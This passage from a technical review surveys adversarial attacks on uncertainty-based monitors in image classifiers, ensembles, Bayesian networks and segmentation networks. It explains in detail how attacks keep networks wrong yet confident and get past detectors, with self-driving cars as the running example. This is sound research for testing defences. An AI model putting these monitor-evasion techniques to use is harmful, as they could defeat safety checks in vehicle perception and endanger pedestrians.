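For a network with this accuracy, the worst possible AURC is about 0.558, which occurs when the network is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. The strongest attack came very close to this. The error rate of about 20% in Galil and El-Yaniv's introduction understates the damage, because on their risk-coverage curve the most confident 20% of answers are almost all wrong.

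The average step in the last row is about two thirds of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker would have to change the numbers after the software has converted them to decimals, or round the change up to a full level. The result shows how fragile the ranking is, but someone changing the scene in front of a camera can't be that precise.

The black-box version of ACE uses ten ResNet-50 networks that the attacker owns in place of the target's parameters, and queries the target only for its predicted label. At ε = 0.005, this attack raised the AURC of a separate ResNet-50 from 0.070 to 0.437, but raised the AURC of EfficientNet-B0 only to 0.185, so it transferred much better to a network of the same design.

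Both versions need the true labels, which are harder to do without. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply them, or that the attacker might not care which predictions are correct. Their example is a lender whose rival wants every approval to look certain and every refusal to look doubtful. The equivalent attack on a vehicle would raise the network's confidence whenever it reports an empty road. This needs no labels, and it does harm exactly when the report is wrong.

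The attack also works on networks that learn when to abstain. SelectiveNet has an extra output, the selector, trained to decide whether the network should answer. A CIFAR-10 version built on VGG-16 answered about 78% of images and got 0.67% of those wrong. At ε = 0.005, an attack on the selector raised this error to 7.7%, while an attack that ignored the selector and targeted the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 8.3%. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the softmax lets the attacker influence the distance to the boundary more directly.

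### Unfamiliar images

Any label a digit classifier gives a photograph of the letter A is wrong, so an attacker only needs to make the classifier confident. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked this case in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. At each step, their method treats the network's current top prediction as the true label and changes the image to make the network assign that prediction a higher probability. The method needs the network's parameters but no labels.

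They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters, with an attack budget of 0.1. They trained others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, with budgets from 0.016 (about four brightness levels) to 0.063. The monitor rejected any prediction with confidence below 0.9. Three of the methods get their uncertainty from one network with a distance-aware last stage. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures the distance to a centre for each class, while DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor rejected after a ten-step attack.

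| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, 0.1 | House numbers, clean | House numbers, 0.016 | House numbers, 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

Without an attack, all three methods work as a monitor should, at least on the house numbers. Under attack, their ranking depends on the dataset, and DUE does worst on letters but apparently best on house numbers.

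DUE's 81% is doubtful evidence of robustness. Every image within a smaller budget is also within a larger one, so a perfect search can't do worse when the budget grows. DUE's rejection rate stayed at about 80% while the budget quadrupled, and even rose slightly at the end, so the search must have missed more effective attack images. DUE computes its prediction partly by random sampling, which makes the gradient noisy, and ten steps may be too few to average out the noise. In one example, the DUE network took a house number 4 for an aeroplane with about 50% confidence, which the monitor would have rejected, but an attack with a budget of 0.031 raised the confidence above 90%.

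### Distance to a class centre

DUQ learns a centre for each class among the network's internal features. For an image whose features lie at distance d_c from the centre of class c, the score for that class is

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the score falls off. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centre and treats a large distance to it as uncertainty. The appeal is that an image unlike any training class should lie far from every centre.

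Ledda and colleagues argue that this makes DUQ easier to attack than methods that average many predictions. DUQ uses only one pass through the network, so the attacker gets exact gradients, whereas each step of their attack on dropout averaged 30 passes. The distance that decides the label is also the uncertainty score, so moving towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty. They conclude that the attack needs no additional perturbation.

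That conclusion is too strong if the image starts close to its own centre. Suppose the centres for "pedestrian" and "empty road" lie 10 units apart, and a clean image of a pedestrian is 1 unit from its own centre, on the line between the two. As the attack moves the image along that line, the distance to the nearest centre rises to 5 at the midpoint and then falls. The score therefore rises and then falls, as entropy does. The attacker still benefits from using a single loss along the whole path, with no weight λ to tune. An unfamiliar image starts far from every centre, so moving it towards the nearest one lowers the score immediately.

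DUQ has one advantage over softmax. To make DUQ confident, an attacker has to bring the features close to a particular point, whereas softmax confidence keeps rising as one output pulls further ahead of the rest, with no limit on the lead. Ledda and colleagues thought they saw this effect when they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network didn't know. Small changes to the images quickly spoiled the uncertainty score, but larger ones didn't reduce accuracy on the accepted images to zero. They suggested that unfamiliar images are hard to push very near such a point.

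Another explanation is their settings. The attack on DUQ took ten steps of 0.001, so unless it began from a random point, no pixel could change by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, though the budget went up to 8 levels. Zeng and colleagues let the attack use the whole budget, and on house numbers DUQ's rejection rate fell from 72% to 13% when the budget doubled to 0.031. On letters, DUQ still rejected 40% of images at a budget of 0.3, so the distance makes the attack harder in some cases. It doesn't appear to on colour photographs at the usual budgets.

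### Evidence for a wrong class

An attack can make an evidential network wrong and confident even more directly, by adding evidence for a wrong class. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for the right one, the network's uncertainty u is 0.20, as before. If an attack adds 10 units for a wrong class, u falls to 0.17, although the label hasn't changed. At 40 units each, the network is split between two answers, yet u is down to 0.11. At 40 against 80, the answer is wrong and u is 0.08. u never rises along this path because it depends on how much evidence there is, not on whether the evidence agrees. The entropy of the class probabilities would still rise at the tie, so a defender who uses evidential networks should check both. Training discourages evidence for wrong classes, which may block this path near the training images, but an attacker can search elsewhere.

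In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four types of network that predict a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities: evidential networks; Prior Networks, which also train on outside images labelled as unfamiliar; DDNet, a single network that imitates an ensemble; and PostNet, which estimates how dense the training data are around an input. They used PGD against the label only and limited the total change, ‖δ‖₂, instead of the change per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a total of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 2.3 brightness levels, and a total of 4 to changing every value by about 18.

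The networks became wrong and stayed certain. In one example, small changes to an image of a frog made a network classify it as a deer or a bird, with at least as much certainty as it had about the original. Kopetzki and colleagues tested how well the networks' uncertainty separated attacked images from clean ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores 50 if there are equal numbers of both.

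| Total change | Evidential | Prior Network | DDNet | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 53 | 56 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 56 | 57 | 42 |
| 4.0 | 43 | 35 | 31 | 31 |

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the lowest value this measure can take is about 31. DDNet and PostNet reached it, so they were more certain about nearly every attacked image than about nearly every clean one. The attack's loss had no uncertainty term. Single-step attacks were easier for these two networks to detect, as they were for the dropout networks in earlier tests.

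Kopetzki and colleagues also report that certainty stops indicating correct answers, but the drop in their scores exaggerates this effect. For evidential networks, the precision-recall score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 97.9 to 10.2 at a total change of 0.5. Guessing scores no better than the share of right answers on this measure, and the attack had made most answers wrong. Much of the drop would therefore occur even if the uncertainty score still ranked the answers well. The detection results in the table don't have this problem.

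When the attack targeted the uncertainty estimate, a total change of 0.5 was enough to make house numbers look familiar to networks trained on CIFAR-10, and to make CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar. The one exception was Sensorless Drive, a tabular dataset, where PostNet's detection score for attacked inputs rose to 99 at the largest change. Estimating the density of the training data is easier with a few dozen measurements than with thousands of pixel values, so an attack that moves an input far from the data is easier to detect.

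In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues kept their negative conclusions about all three uses: spotting errors, attacks and unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports that several recent extensions of evidential networks recognise unfamiliar inputs better, but that gradient attacks can still make such inputs look familiar. In its example, a standard evidential network was given a clothing image from outside its training classes and produced more and more evidence as the attack grew.

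The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Malinin and Gales, who introduced their swap attack to test Prior Networks. On these networks, the attack swaps the parameters of the whole Dirichlet distribution. It produced the chosen class in about 45% of cases on a standard Prior Network, and in about 40% on one that had also trained on single-step attacks. Both attacks took many more iterations than the plain network needed. Detection of the attacks fell by only about 10 percentage points. Malinin and Gales concluded that training a network on how to behave far from its data leaves an attacker few ways to avoid detection.

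Their attack probably had a stricter objective than it needed. A real attacker needs only a wrong label and a score below the threshold, while the swap requires the entire distribution to match a particular target. Ordinary iterative attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor reached a joint success rate of 80% on the same standard Prior Network, at a budget of 30. The two rates measure different things, but a purpose-built attack that appears weaker than an ordinary one is a sign of a poor objective. Ordinary iterative attacks were less successful against the network trained on attacks, peaking at 15%, but Malinin and Gales called for tests with stronger attacks.

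They also tried the swap attack without access to the target's parameters, building it on one network and applying it to another of the same type. It failed on every kind of network they tested, including the plain one, where it had succeeded almost every time with full access.

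## Do ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks stop the attack?

Malinin and Gales's swap attack succeeded almost every time on the network they built it for, but failed on a second network of the same type. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks take advantage of this difference by running the same image through several networks, so an attacker has to make most of them give the same wrong answer with one set of pixel changes. This usually makes the attack harder, but an attacker who has the parameters can usually still succeed.

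### One image against several networks

Suppose an ensemble of five networks chooses between the two classes from the earlier examples, and the true class is "pedestrian". Each network that resists the attack assigns 99% probability to "pedestrian", and each fooled network assigns 99% to "empty road".

| Networks fooled | Averaged answer | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
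| 0 of 5 | right | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | right | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 2 of 5 | right | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 5 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 of 5 | wrong | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 5 of 5 | wrong | 0.06 | 0 |

If the vehicle brakes when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats, one network that still detects the pedestrian is enough to make it brake. With more than two classes, the fooled networks also have to predict the same wrong class. If each is confident in a different one, their average prediction is spread across those classes and has high entropy.

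Adding networks of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If only one network in an ensemble of ten resists the attack, the entropy is 0.34 nats, too low to trigger the monitor. To avoid triggering it, the attacker must fool all five networks in an ensemble of five, nine out of ten, or 81 out of a hundred. Extra members therefore help only if they react to the attack differently from the existing members.

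Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks often don't stop the attack. Carlini and Wagner note that an adversarial example for one network is often adversarial for another, even when the two were trained with completely different methods and data. The members of a standard ensemble are much more alike, since they usually share a design and a training set, and the copies that dropout produces even share their weights.

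An attacker who has all the parameters doesn't need to rely on transfer, because the averaged prediction is itself a function of the pixels. If p_t(y) is the probability that network t gives the true class y, the attacker can raise

L = −log[ (1/T) Σ_t p_t(y) ]

by following its gradient, exactly as with one network. Feng and colleagues recommend this loss over the average of the networks' separate losses, which gives a weaker attack for the usual loss functions. Suppose one network gives the true class 90% and another gives it 0.01%. The average of their losses is 4.7, which looks like a great success, although the averaged probability of the true class is still 45%. The gradient of the average loss also pushes about ten times as hard on the raw outputs of the network that is already wrong. The loss of the averaged prediction puts nearly all its force on the network that is still right.

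An attacker who targets a chosen wrong class can safely minimize the average of the networks' separate losses. That average can be low only if nearly every network gives the chosen class a high probability, which also keeps the uncertainty low.

Errors in computing the gradient can make a Bayesian network look much more robust than it is. Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, reported that a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful way to approximate Bayesian inference, kept 97% accuracy on MNIST digits under PGD. Feng and colleagues found that the code averaged gradients instead of predictions and applied softmax twice. Very large raw outputs also overflowed the arithmetic and set many gradients to zero. After they corrected these errors, accuracy under PGD was about 2%. They didn't dispute the original theory, which concerns networks with unlimited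 training data.

### A dropout detector that took two attempts

The earliest careful test of several predictions against an adaptive attacker concerns a detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017. An attacker can easily control the confidence a network reports, so they ran the network many times with dropout on and measured how much the answers varied. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass r, and the uncertainty over L passes is

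U(x) = (1/L) Σ_r ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ_r F_r(x)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. This equals the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes. The detector calls an image adversarial if U exceeds a threshold, which Carlini and Wagner set to 0.02. With two classes, that corresponds to a probability that typically swings by ten percentage points from pass to pass. They used 30 passes and found that the exact number made little difference above 20.

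They began with ordinary attacks. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the images from FGSM and from another simple attack that changes selected pixels, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. (Ledda and colleagues later gave the dataset as CIFAR-10, but it is MNIST in the original paper.) Against Carlini and Wagner's own iterative attack, which searches for the smallest total change that produces a chosen wrong class, the detector caught 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This search tends to stop just past the boundary, where switching units off can easily flip the answer, so these figures are probably close to the detector's best case.

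Their first adaptive attack reused an idea that had already broken detectors built as separate networks. They added an artificial "adversarial" class to the classifier, with the score

(1 + U(x) − τ) · max_i Z(x)_i

where Z(x)_i are the network's raw outputs and τ is the threshold. This class has the highest score exactly when the detector would fire. An image that the enlarged classifier assigns to the chosen wrong class has therefore passed the detector too, so a single attack on the enlarged classifier should defeat both parts. It didn't, and the detector still caught 60% of the images.

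The cause was the attack's search, which minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the loss, and finds c by trial. This works when the loss stays on roughly one scale, as raw outputs do. U comes from softmax probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c suits the whole search. A researcher who stopped here could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most images from an adaptive white-box attack.

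The attack that worked left U out altogether. Carlini and Wagner fixed K random dropout patterns, which gave them K ordinary networks, and added up a separate loss for each:

max( max_{i≠t} Z(x)_i − Z(x)_t , −κ )

Here t is the chosen wrong class and κ is a safety margin. Once a network favours class t by the full margin, its loss stops changing, and only the networks that have not reached the margin still influence the attack. If K is large enough, a new random pattern will very probably also give class t. The answers then agree, so U falls even though the attack never computes it. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

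Attacking the network with dropout also required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average total change ‖δ‖₂ rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner describe as close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the changes remained invisible. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a total change of 1.1 is about five brightness levels per value. Later work usually allows changes of up to 8/255, or eight levels per value, so tests at that limit already allow the larger changes that dropout requires.

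Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger image change to the attacker's uncertainty about which units will be off. The image has to fool networks that the attacker has never seen, which is the same problem as transferring an attack to someone else's model. On CIFAR-10, transferable adversarial examples needed about four times the change of ordinary ones, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. If this explanation is right, hiding the parameters should also add little protection, as was the case in their test on MNIST. They trained two networks on different subsets of the data and attacked one to fool the other. The attack transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with about 15% more change.

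Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and reported that dropout was the only one they had not completely broken. They also considered it the most promising direction for later work, if someone could find a way to stop attacks from transferring.

### Ensembles and dropout on CIFAR-10

Ledda and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles under the same attacks six years later. Their dropout networks switched off units after every convolutional and linear layer. Some had dropout in training, and others had it inserted afterwards into a finished network. The ensembles had five members. All three attacks used PGD through an average over sampled predictions:

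- The minimum-variance attack lowers the variance of the predictions directly. In practice it minimises the logarithm of the variance, which worked better.
- The auto-target attack raises the averaged probability of the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack raises the averaged probability of whatever class is already on top.

Lowering the variance makes the predictions similar, but they can still all have low confidence. The stabilising attack makes them both similar and confident, which reduces the entropy as well as the variance. It was more effective than the other two attacks against both kinds of dropout.

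At a budget of 8/255, all the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶. The variance of networks with trained-in dropout fell only to around 10⁻⁴, although it had started at a similar level. Inserted dropout started with a higher variance, which was harder to reduce to zero. Ledda and colleagues were surprised that ensembles, widely regarded as the more accurate method, were the least robust of those they tested.

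Carlini and Wagner's explanation may also account for this. An attack on the ensemble has to fool five fixed networks, all of which the attacker has. Dropout keeps changing the networks. The attack in the dropout test averaged 30 random networks at each step, and the experimenters then measured the variance with 100 new ones.

The hundredfold gap matters less for a monitor than it seems. A variance of 10⁻⁶ means that the probabilities differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, and 10⁻⁴ means about one percentage point. Feinman's threshold of 0.02 is 200 times higher than 10⁻⁴. That threshold suited a different network, but any threshold low enough to catch either attack would also set off alarms for ordinary disagreements of a percentage point or two.

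The minimum-variance and stabilising attacks left the networks' accuracy unchanged, so the low variances mostly come from networks that were correct and confident. Only the auto-target attack was designed to change the prediction, and on some networks it still lowered the variance less than the stabilising attack did, even at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 curves are therefore better evidence that an attacker can lower an ensemble's variance than that an attacker can make it wrong and confident at the same time.

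The test with unfamiliar images closes part of this gap, because any answer to them is wrong. Ledda and colleagues used the same mixture as for DUQ, with 600 familiar images and 900 unfamiliar ones, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. If it rejects nothing, the network can be right on at most 40% of this mixture. A perfect monitor would reject the unfamiliar images first, raising accuracy towards its normal level. Without an attack, all the methods came reasonably close to this. As the attack budget grew, they got worse, until they rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. The stabilising attack at 8/255 completely broke the ensemble and the inserted dropout, while trained-in dropout held up best.

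### Bayesian networks and the two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues designed an attack, PGD+, to make a network both wrong and confident. Combining these goals in a single loss makes them conflict until the label flips, so PGD+ has two stages. The first 40 steps are aimed only at changing the label. Another 40 steps start from the resulting image and lower the uncertainty, while keeping the total change from the original image within the budget.

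The attack uses the network's own prediction in place of the true label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer. Each step averages over ten networks drawn from the Bayesian distribution. Feng and colleagues chose the two-stage version after finding it stronger than both an 80-step attack against the label and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

Besides Monte Carlo dropout, they tested three ways to train a Bayesian network. Given enough computing time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes. Weight-space variational inference fits the centre and width of a separate bell curve for each weight. Function-space variational inference fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead, and was the best approximate method at the time for recognising unfamiliar data.

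The table compares the 40-step attack on the label with the two-stage attack, using budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Half of the test images are clean and half are attacked, and the monitor rejects the most uncertain images first. The score, average selective accuracy, is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the attack always causes an error and the network is otherwise perfect, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect monitor rejects all the attacked images first, reaches 100% accuracy when it has rejected half of the images, and scores 87.5. A random monitor scores 50, and the worst possible monitor, which rejects all the clean images first, scores 12.5.

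| Method | MNIST, label only | MNIST, two-stage | Fashion, label only | Fashion, two-stage | CIFAR-10, label only | CIFAR-10, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63 | 60 | 48 | 41 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 23 | 20 |
| Weight-space variational | 35 | 20 | 31 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Function-space variational | 39 | 18 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 20 |

On CIFAR-10 all three approximate methods scored about 20, far below chance, so a user who accepted only the most certain answers would have kept mostly attacked images, on which the networks were both wrong and confident. In the accuracy tests, every Bayesian network got between about 0.4% and 7% of its answers right under the 40-step attack, much the same as networks with fixed weights.

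The second stage made the most difference on MNIST, where it cut the function-space method's score from 39 to 18. On CIFAR-10 it changed almost nothing, because attacking the label for 40 steps had already made uncertainty lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. For dropout on MNIST, the two-stage attack did slightly worse than the simple one.

Better approximations didn't reliably help. Feng and colleagues conclude that the function-space method is more robust than the other two approximations on ResNet-18. But its lead on CIFAR-10 is less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs, and it had the lowest score of all in the MNIST test, which used a smaller network.

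### The network that held out

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the exception. On MNIST, its score stayed at 60 under the two-stage attack, about a quarter of the way from a random monitor's score to a perfect one. Its uncertainty still identified some of the attacked digits, even though the attack had cut the network's accuracy on them to well under 1%.

Feng and colleagues found that every approximation was less robust than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on these scores, possibly because the approximations sample less varied networks. Approximate methods tend to explore the neighbourhood of one solution, as Smith and Gal found for dropout, and networks from one neighbourhood are likely to fail together. Samples from the true distribution may come from more distant solutions, which would make it harder to fool them all with one set of pixel changes. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how much the sampled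 networks differ.

The attack may also have been too weak. It drew ten networks per step, and Feng and colleagues saw no need for more because ten was enough to break the other methods. But if this network's samples are more varied, ten of them represent the whole distribution less well, so a larger number might matter here. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack shows how a weak search can make a defence look strong. Repeating the attack with more samples per step, or with a separate loss for each network, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

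The advantage was limited, however, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, worse than rejecting images at random. Feng and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty of unfamiliar images, showing clothing to the digit networks, digits to the clothing networks and house numbers to the CIFAR-10 networks. Without an attack, all the methods scored between 75 and 84. After a 40-step attack, the approximate methods scored between 15 and 21, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47 on the digit networks and 45 on the clothing networks, both worse than a random monitor. The exception therefore covers attacked digits but not attacked unfamiliar images shown to the same network.

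The method also doesn't scale. The network had about 100,000 parameters, near the method's practical limit, and ResNet-18, a small network for a vehicle camera, has roughly a hundred times as many. Whether a large network trained this way would resist the attack is unknown, and vehicles are unlikely to use one soon, since they would also have to run many sampled networks on every frame.

### Two detectors that reportedly survived

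Two other groups attacked their own sampling detectors and reported some robustness, but in both cases the test was weaker than the attacks above.

Ordinary dropout gives every unit in a layer the same chance of being off. The method in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) instead computes, for each image, the dropout probabilities that make the output vary least. The output should then vary very little for clean images, which lets the defender lower the detection threshold, but still vary a lot for attacked ones.

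The test used photographs of cats and dogs at 224 by 224 pixels, much larger than the images in most of these experiments. The joint attack raised the classification loss and lowered the variance of the sampled predictions, with a weight μ on the variance. Adding the variance term reduced the share of images misclassified under attack for every sampling method tested, and changed the detectors' AUC only slightly.

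But the attack took a single step and started from the clean image, where the uncertainty term works against changing the answer. Its success rate should therefore fall as μ grows, with any detector. The two-stage attack avoids this conflict. Sheikholeslami and colleagues explain that the full problem is hard to optimise because the sampling probabilities depend on the image, but Carlini and Wagner got past a similar obstacle by leaving the variance out and fooling each sampled network.

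Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, used a network's hidden layers rather than its output to detect attacks. They ran each image through a Bayesian network several times and recorded the values in selected hidden layers. For each layer, they measured how far the distribution of these values lay from the distribution for training images of the predicted class. A small classifier, trained on clean and attacked images, used these distances to decide whether an image had been attacked. The detector's AUC was 0.971 against PGD on CIFAR-10. The random weights mattered a great deal, since the same detector on an ordinary network was often no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

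Li and colleagues then designed an attack against their own detector. They considered the detector's gradient too hard to compute, because the detector simulates distributions and estimates distances between them. They had noticed that hidden values spread more widely for images attacked with PGD than for clean images. To reduce that spread, they added a penalty that keeps the output scores of the different classes close together. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detector caught at two false alarm rates.

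| Dataset | PGD, 1% false alarms | Tailored attack, 1% | PGD, 10% false alarms | Tailored attack, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.2% | 92% | 61% |
| MNIST | 73% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| ImageNet subset | 73% | 22% | 95% | 79% |

Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as "not bad" because the AUC fell only to 0.893. For a vehicle, the relevant figure is the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and even that false-alarm rate may be too high. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds at 1%, and three every second at 10%. At 1%, the detector caught two in a thousand attacked CIFAR-10 images, even though the attack didn't use the detector's gradient.

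However, the tailored attack makes the softmax output less confident because it pushes the class scores together. A monitor that also checked the entropy of that output might catch many of these images. An attacker would then have to get past both checks with the same image, which Li and colleagues didn't try.

### More members, different members, hidden members

Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles could be more robust, though they need more computation, but they tested only five members. The arithmetic at the start of this section gives some reason to doubt this, because if the networks tend to fail together, a tenth member adds little to the first nine. The attacker's computation per step grows in proportion to the number of networks, as the defender's does. The defender has to do this computation for every frame while driving, whereas an attacker who prepares an image in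 advance can take as long as necessary.

Diversity is more likely to help, but the evidence is indirect, mainly the score of 60 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the larger changes an attacker must make when dropout patterns are random. Mixing different network designs might help more than mixing random starts. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack did some damage to a network whose design differed from those the attacker used, but much less, and the attack only targeted confidence. An attacker with the parameters of a mixed ensemble could add up its members' losses, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout networks, so the attack would again need a larger change but would still be possible.

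Nearly all of these results come from images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Larger images probably favour the attacker because they have more pixels to change, and Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack. Feng and colleagues provide some direct evidence about dropout on larger images. They repeated Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test with the errors corrected, added a 40-step attack and a variant of the two-stage attack, and found that detection failed completely. However, that network used dropout only in its last part, and none of these papers includes the corresponding test on an ensemble of full-size image networks.

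In most of the tests, the attackers also had the parameters of every network. Feng and colleagues leave open how their Bayesian networks would fare against an attacker who has to build the image on a substitute. A manufacturer could keep some ensemble members secret or periodically train new ones, so that the attacker would have to rely on images transferring from other networks. Carlini and Wagner's 90% transfer rate on MNIST suggests that this helps only a little when the attacker trains similar networks on similar data and attacks many of them at once. Malinin and Gales's failed swap attack suggests that secrecy helps more, but they built it on a single network and aimed at an exact output. A stronger test would build the two-stage attack on a group of substitute networks and apply it to an ensemble that the attacker has never seen.

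## Does the attack work on segmentation and object detection?

In the tests so far, a network gave one answer per image and the monitor read one score. Many of a vehicle's perception networks produce more than that. A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, and an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The monitor has to pool all these scores to decide whether to brake. Researchers have shown many times that attacks make such networks wrong, but few have measured the effect on uncertainty. An attacker may not need to lower a detector's uncertainty, because an object that the detector misses has no score.

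### Pooling pixel scores

Suppose a pedestrian covers 5,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel camera image. The network is unsure about the pedestrian, so its entropy is 1 nat at each of those pixels and 0.05 everywhere else. The average over the image is 0.055, compared with 0.050 if the network were as sure of the pedestrian as of everything else. Because this difference is so small, an attacker could give all 5,000 pixels the wrong class without making any of them confident, and a threshold on the average would be unlikely to detect it.

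Using the highest pixel score would instead make the vehicle brake repeatedly. Segmentation networks are usually uncertain along the edges of objects, so almost every image contains some high scores. A more useful monitor would pool the scores over a region, such as the lane ahead. The attacker would then have to lower the uncertainty throughout that region, including along the edges of objects.

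### Removing the edges

Ledda and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They used a ready-made fully convolutional network, an early type of segmentation network, and added dropout at a rate of 0.1. The attack had a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and took 100 PGD steps, each averaged over 20 random passes. Without an attack, the network segmented the objects imperfectly, but its uncertainty was high in the right places, along the edges and on objects it had missed.

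Their minimum-variance attack lowered the variance overall but had less effect on the edges, probably because the network has to switch abruptly from one class to another there. Their next attack got rid of the edges by pushing every pixel ω towards the same class c:

minimise −Σ_ω log p_ω(c)

The attack targeted the class that already covered most of the image, usually the background, so that it had the fewest pixels to relabel. This lowered both the variance and the entropy at every pixel. Forcing a wrong label over a large area did relabel much of the image, but it lowered the uncertainty less.

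The background attack, which Ledda and colleagues present as an attack on uncertainty alone, is also a joint attack on any pixel that belongs to an object, since "background" is the wrong label there. On a road, the equivalent attack would label a pedestrian as road. Even a simple plausibility check would flag an image labelled entirely as road, so an attacker would probably relabel only the pedestrian. Those pixels would then have the same label as their surroundings, leaving no edge for the network to be uncertain about. Ledda and colleagues didn't try this, and their test is only a small illustration, with results for two images at one budget and no overall figures. A larger budget might also have made the wrong-label attack more confident, by moving the pixels further past the class boundary.

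### Other attacks on segmentation

Most other work on segmentation measures accuracy, but *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also records the confidence and entropy of a network called CRF-RNN under single-step FGSM attacks. The network's confidence was clearly correlated with the share of accuracy it kept under attack. Maag and Fischer's detection method, and later work such as *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), also use uncertainty to spot attacks. But single-step attacks were the easiest to detect in image classification too, and the correlation doesn't show what a many-step attack would do.

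Weak attacks are a particular problem in tests of segmentation networks. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, re-tested well-known robust models with a combination of new attacks and the strongest existing ones. Most of the models were far more sensitive to attack than earlier tests had suggested. Any claim that a segmentation monitor withstands attack should therefore be tested to a high standard, and so should Ledda and colleagues' finding that wrong labels stay relatively uncertain.

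*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) weights each pixel's loss according to how uncertain the network is there. The weighting is meant to make the attack reduce accuracy further, not to get it past a monitor.

Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, designed a patch that resembles a manhole cover and makes a network label empty road as an obstacle. In images from the CARLA simulator, the patch changed the label of 96% of the road pixels it covered. Part of the loss rewards a high probability for one of the obstacle classes, such as a wall or a vehicle, so the attack should also lower the entropy at those pixels, but Suryanto and colleagues measured only the errors, not the uncertainty. As with APRICOT's false objects, a monitor that responds by braking wouldn't prevent the harm.

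### Obstacles that belong to no class

A standard segmentation network has to give every pixel one of the classes it knows, even if the pixel shows a crate that has fallen off a lorry. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) shows an example in which the network PSPNet labels clearly visible obstacles as road without any attack. In such a case, an attacker would only need to suppress the uncertainty, because the label is already wrong.

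Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared methods that score how unfamiliar each pixel looks. One of their benchmarks has 327 images of roads with objects from outside the training classes. They set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels and counted the ordinary pixels it also flagged.

| Score | Ordinary pixels flagged |
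|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50% |
| Softmax confidence | 17% |
| RbA, trained with pasted-in objects | 0.08% |

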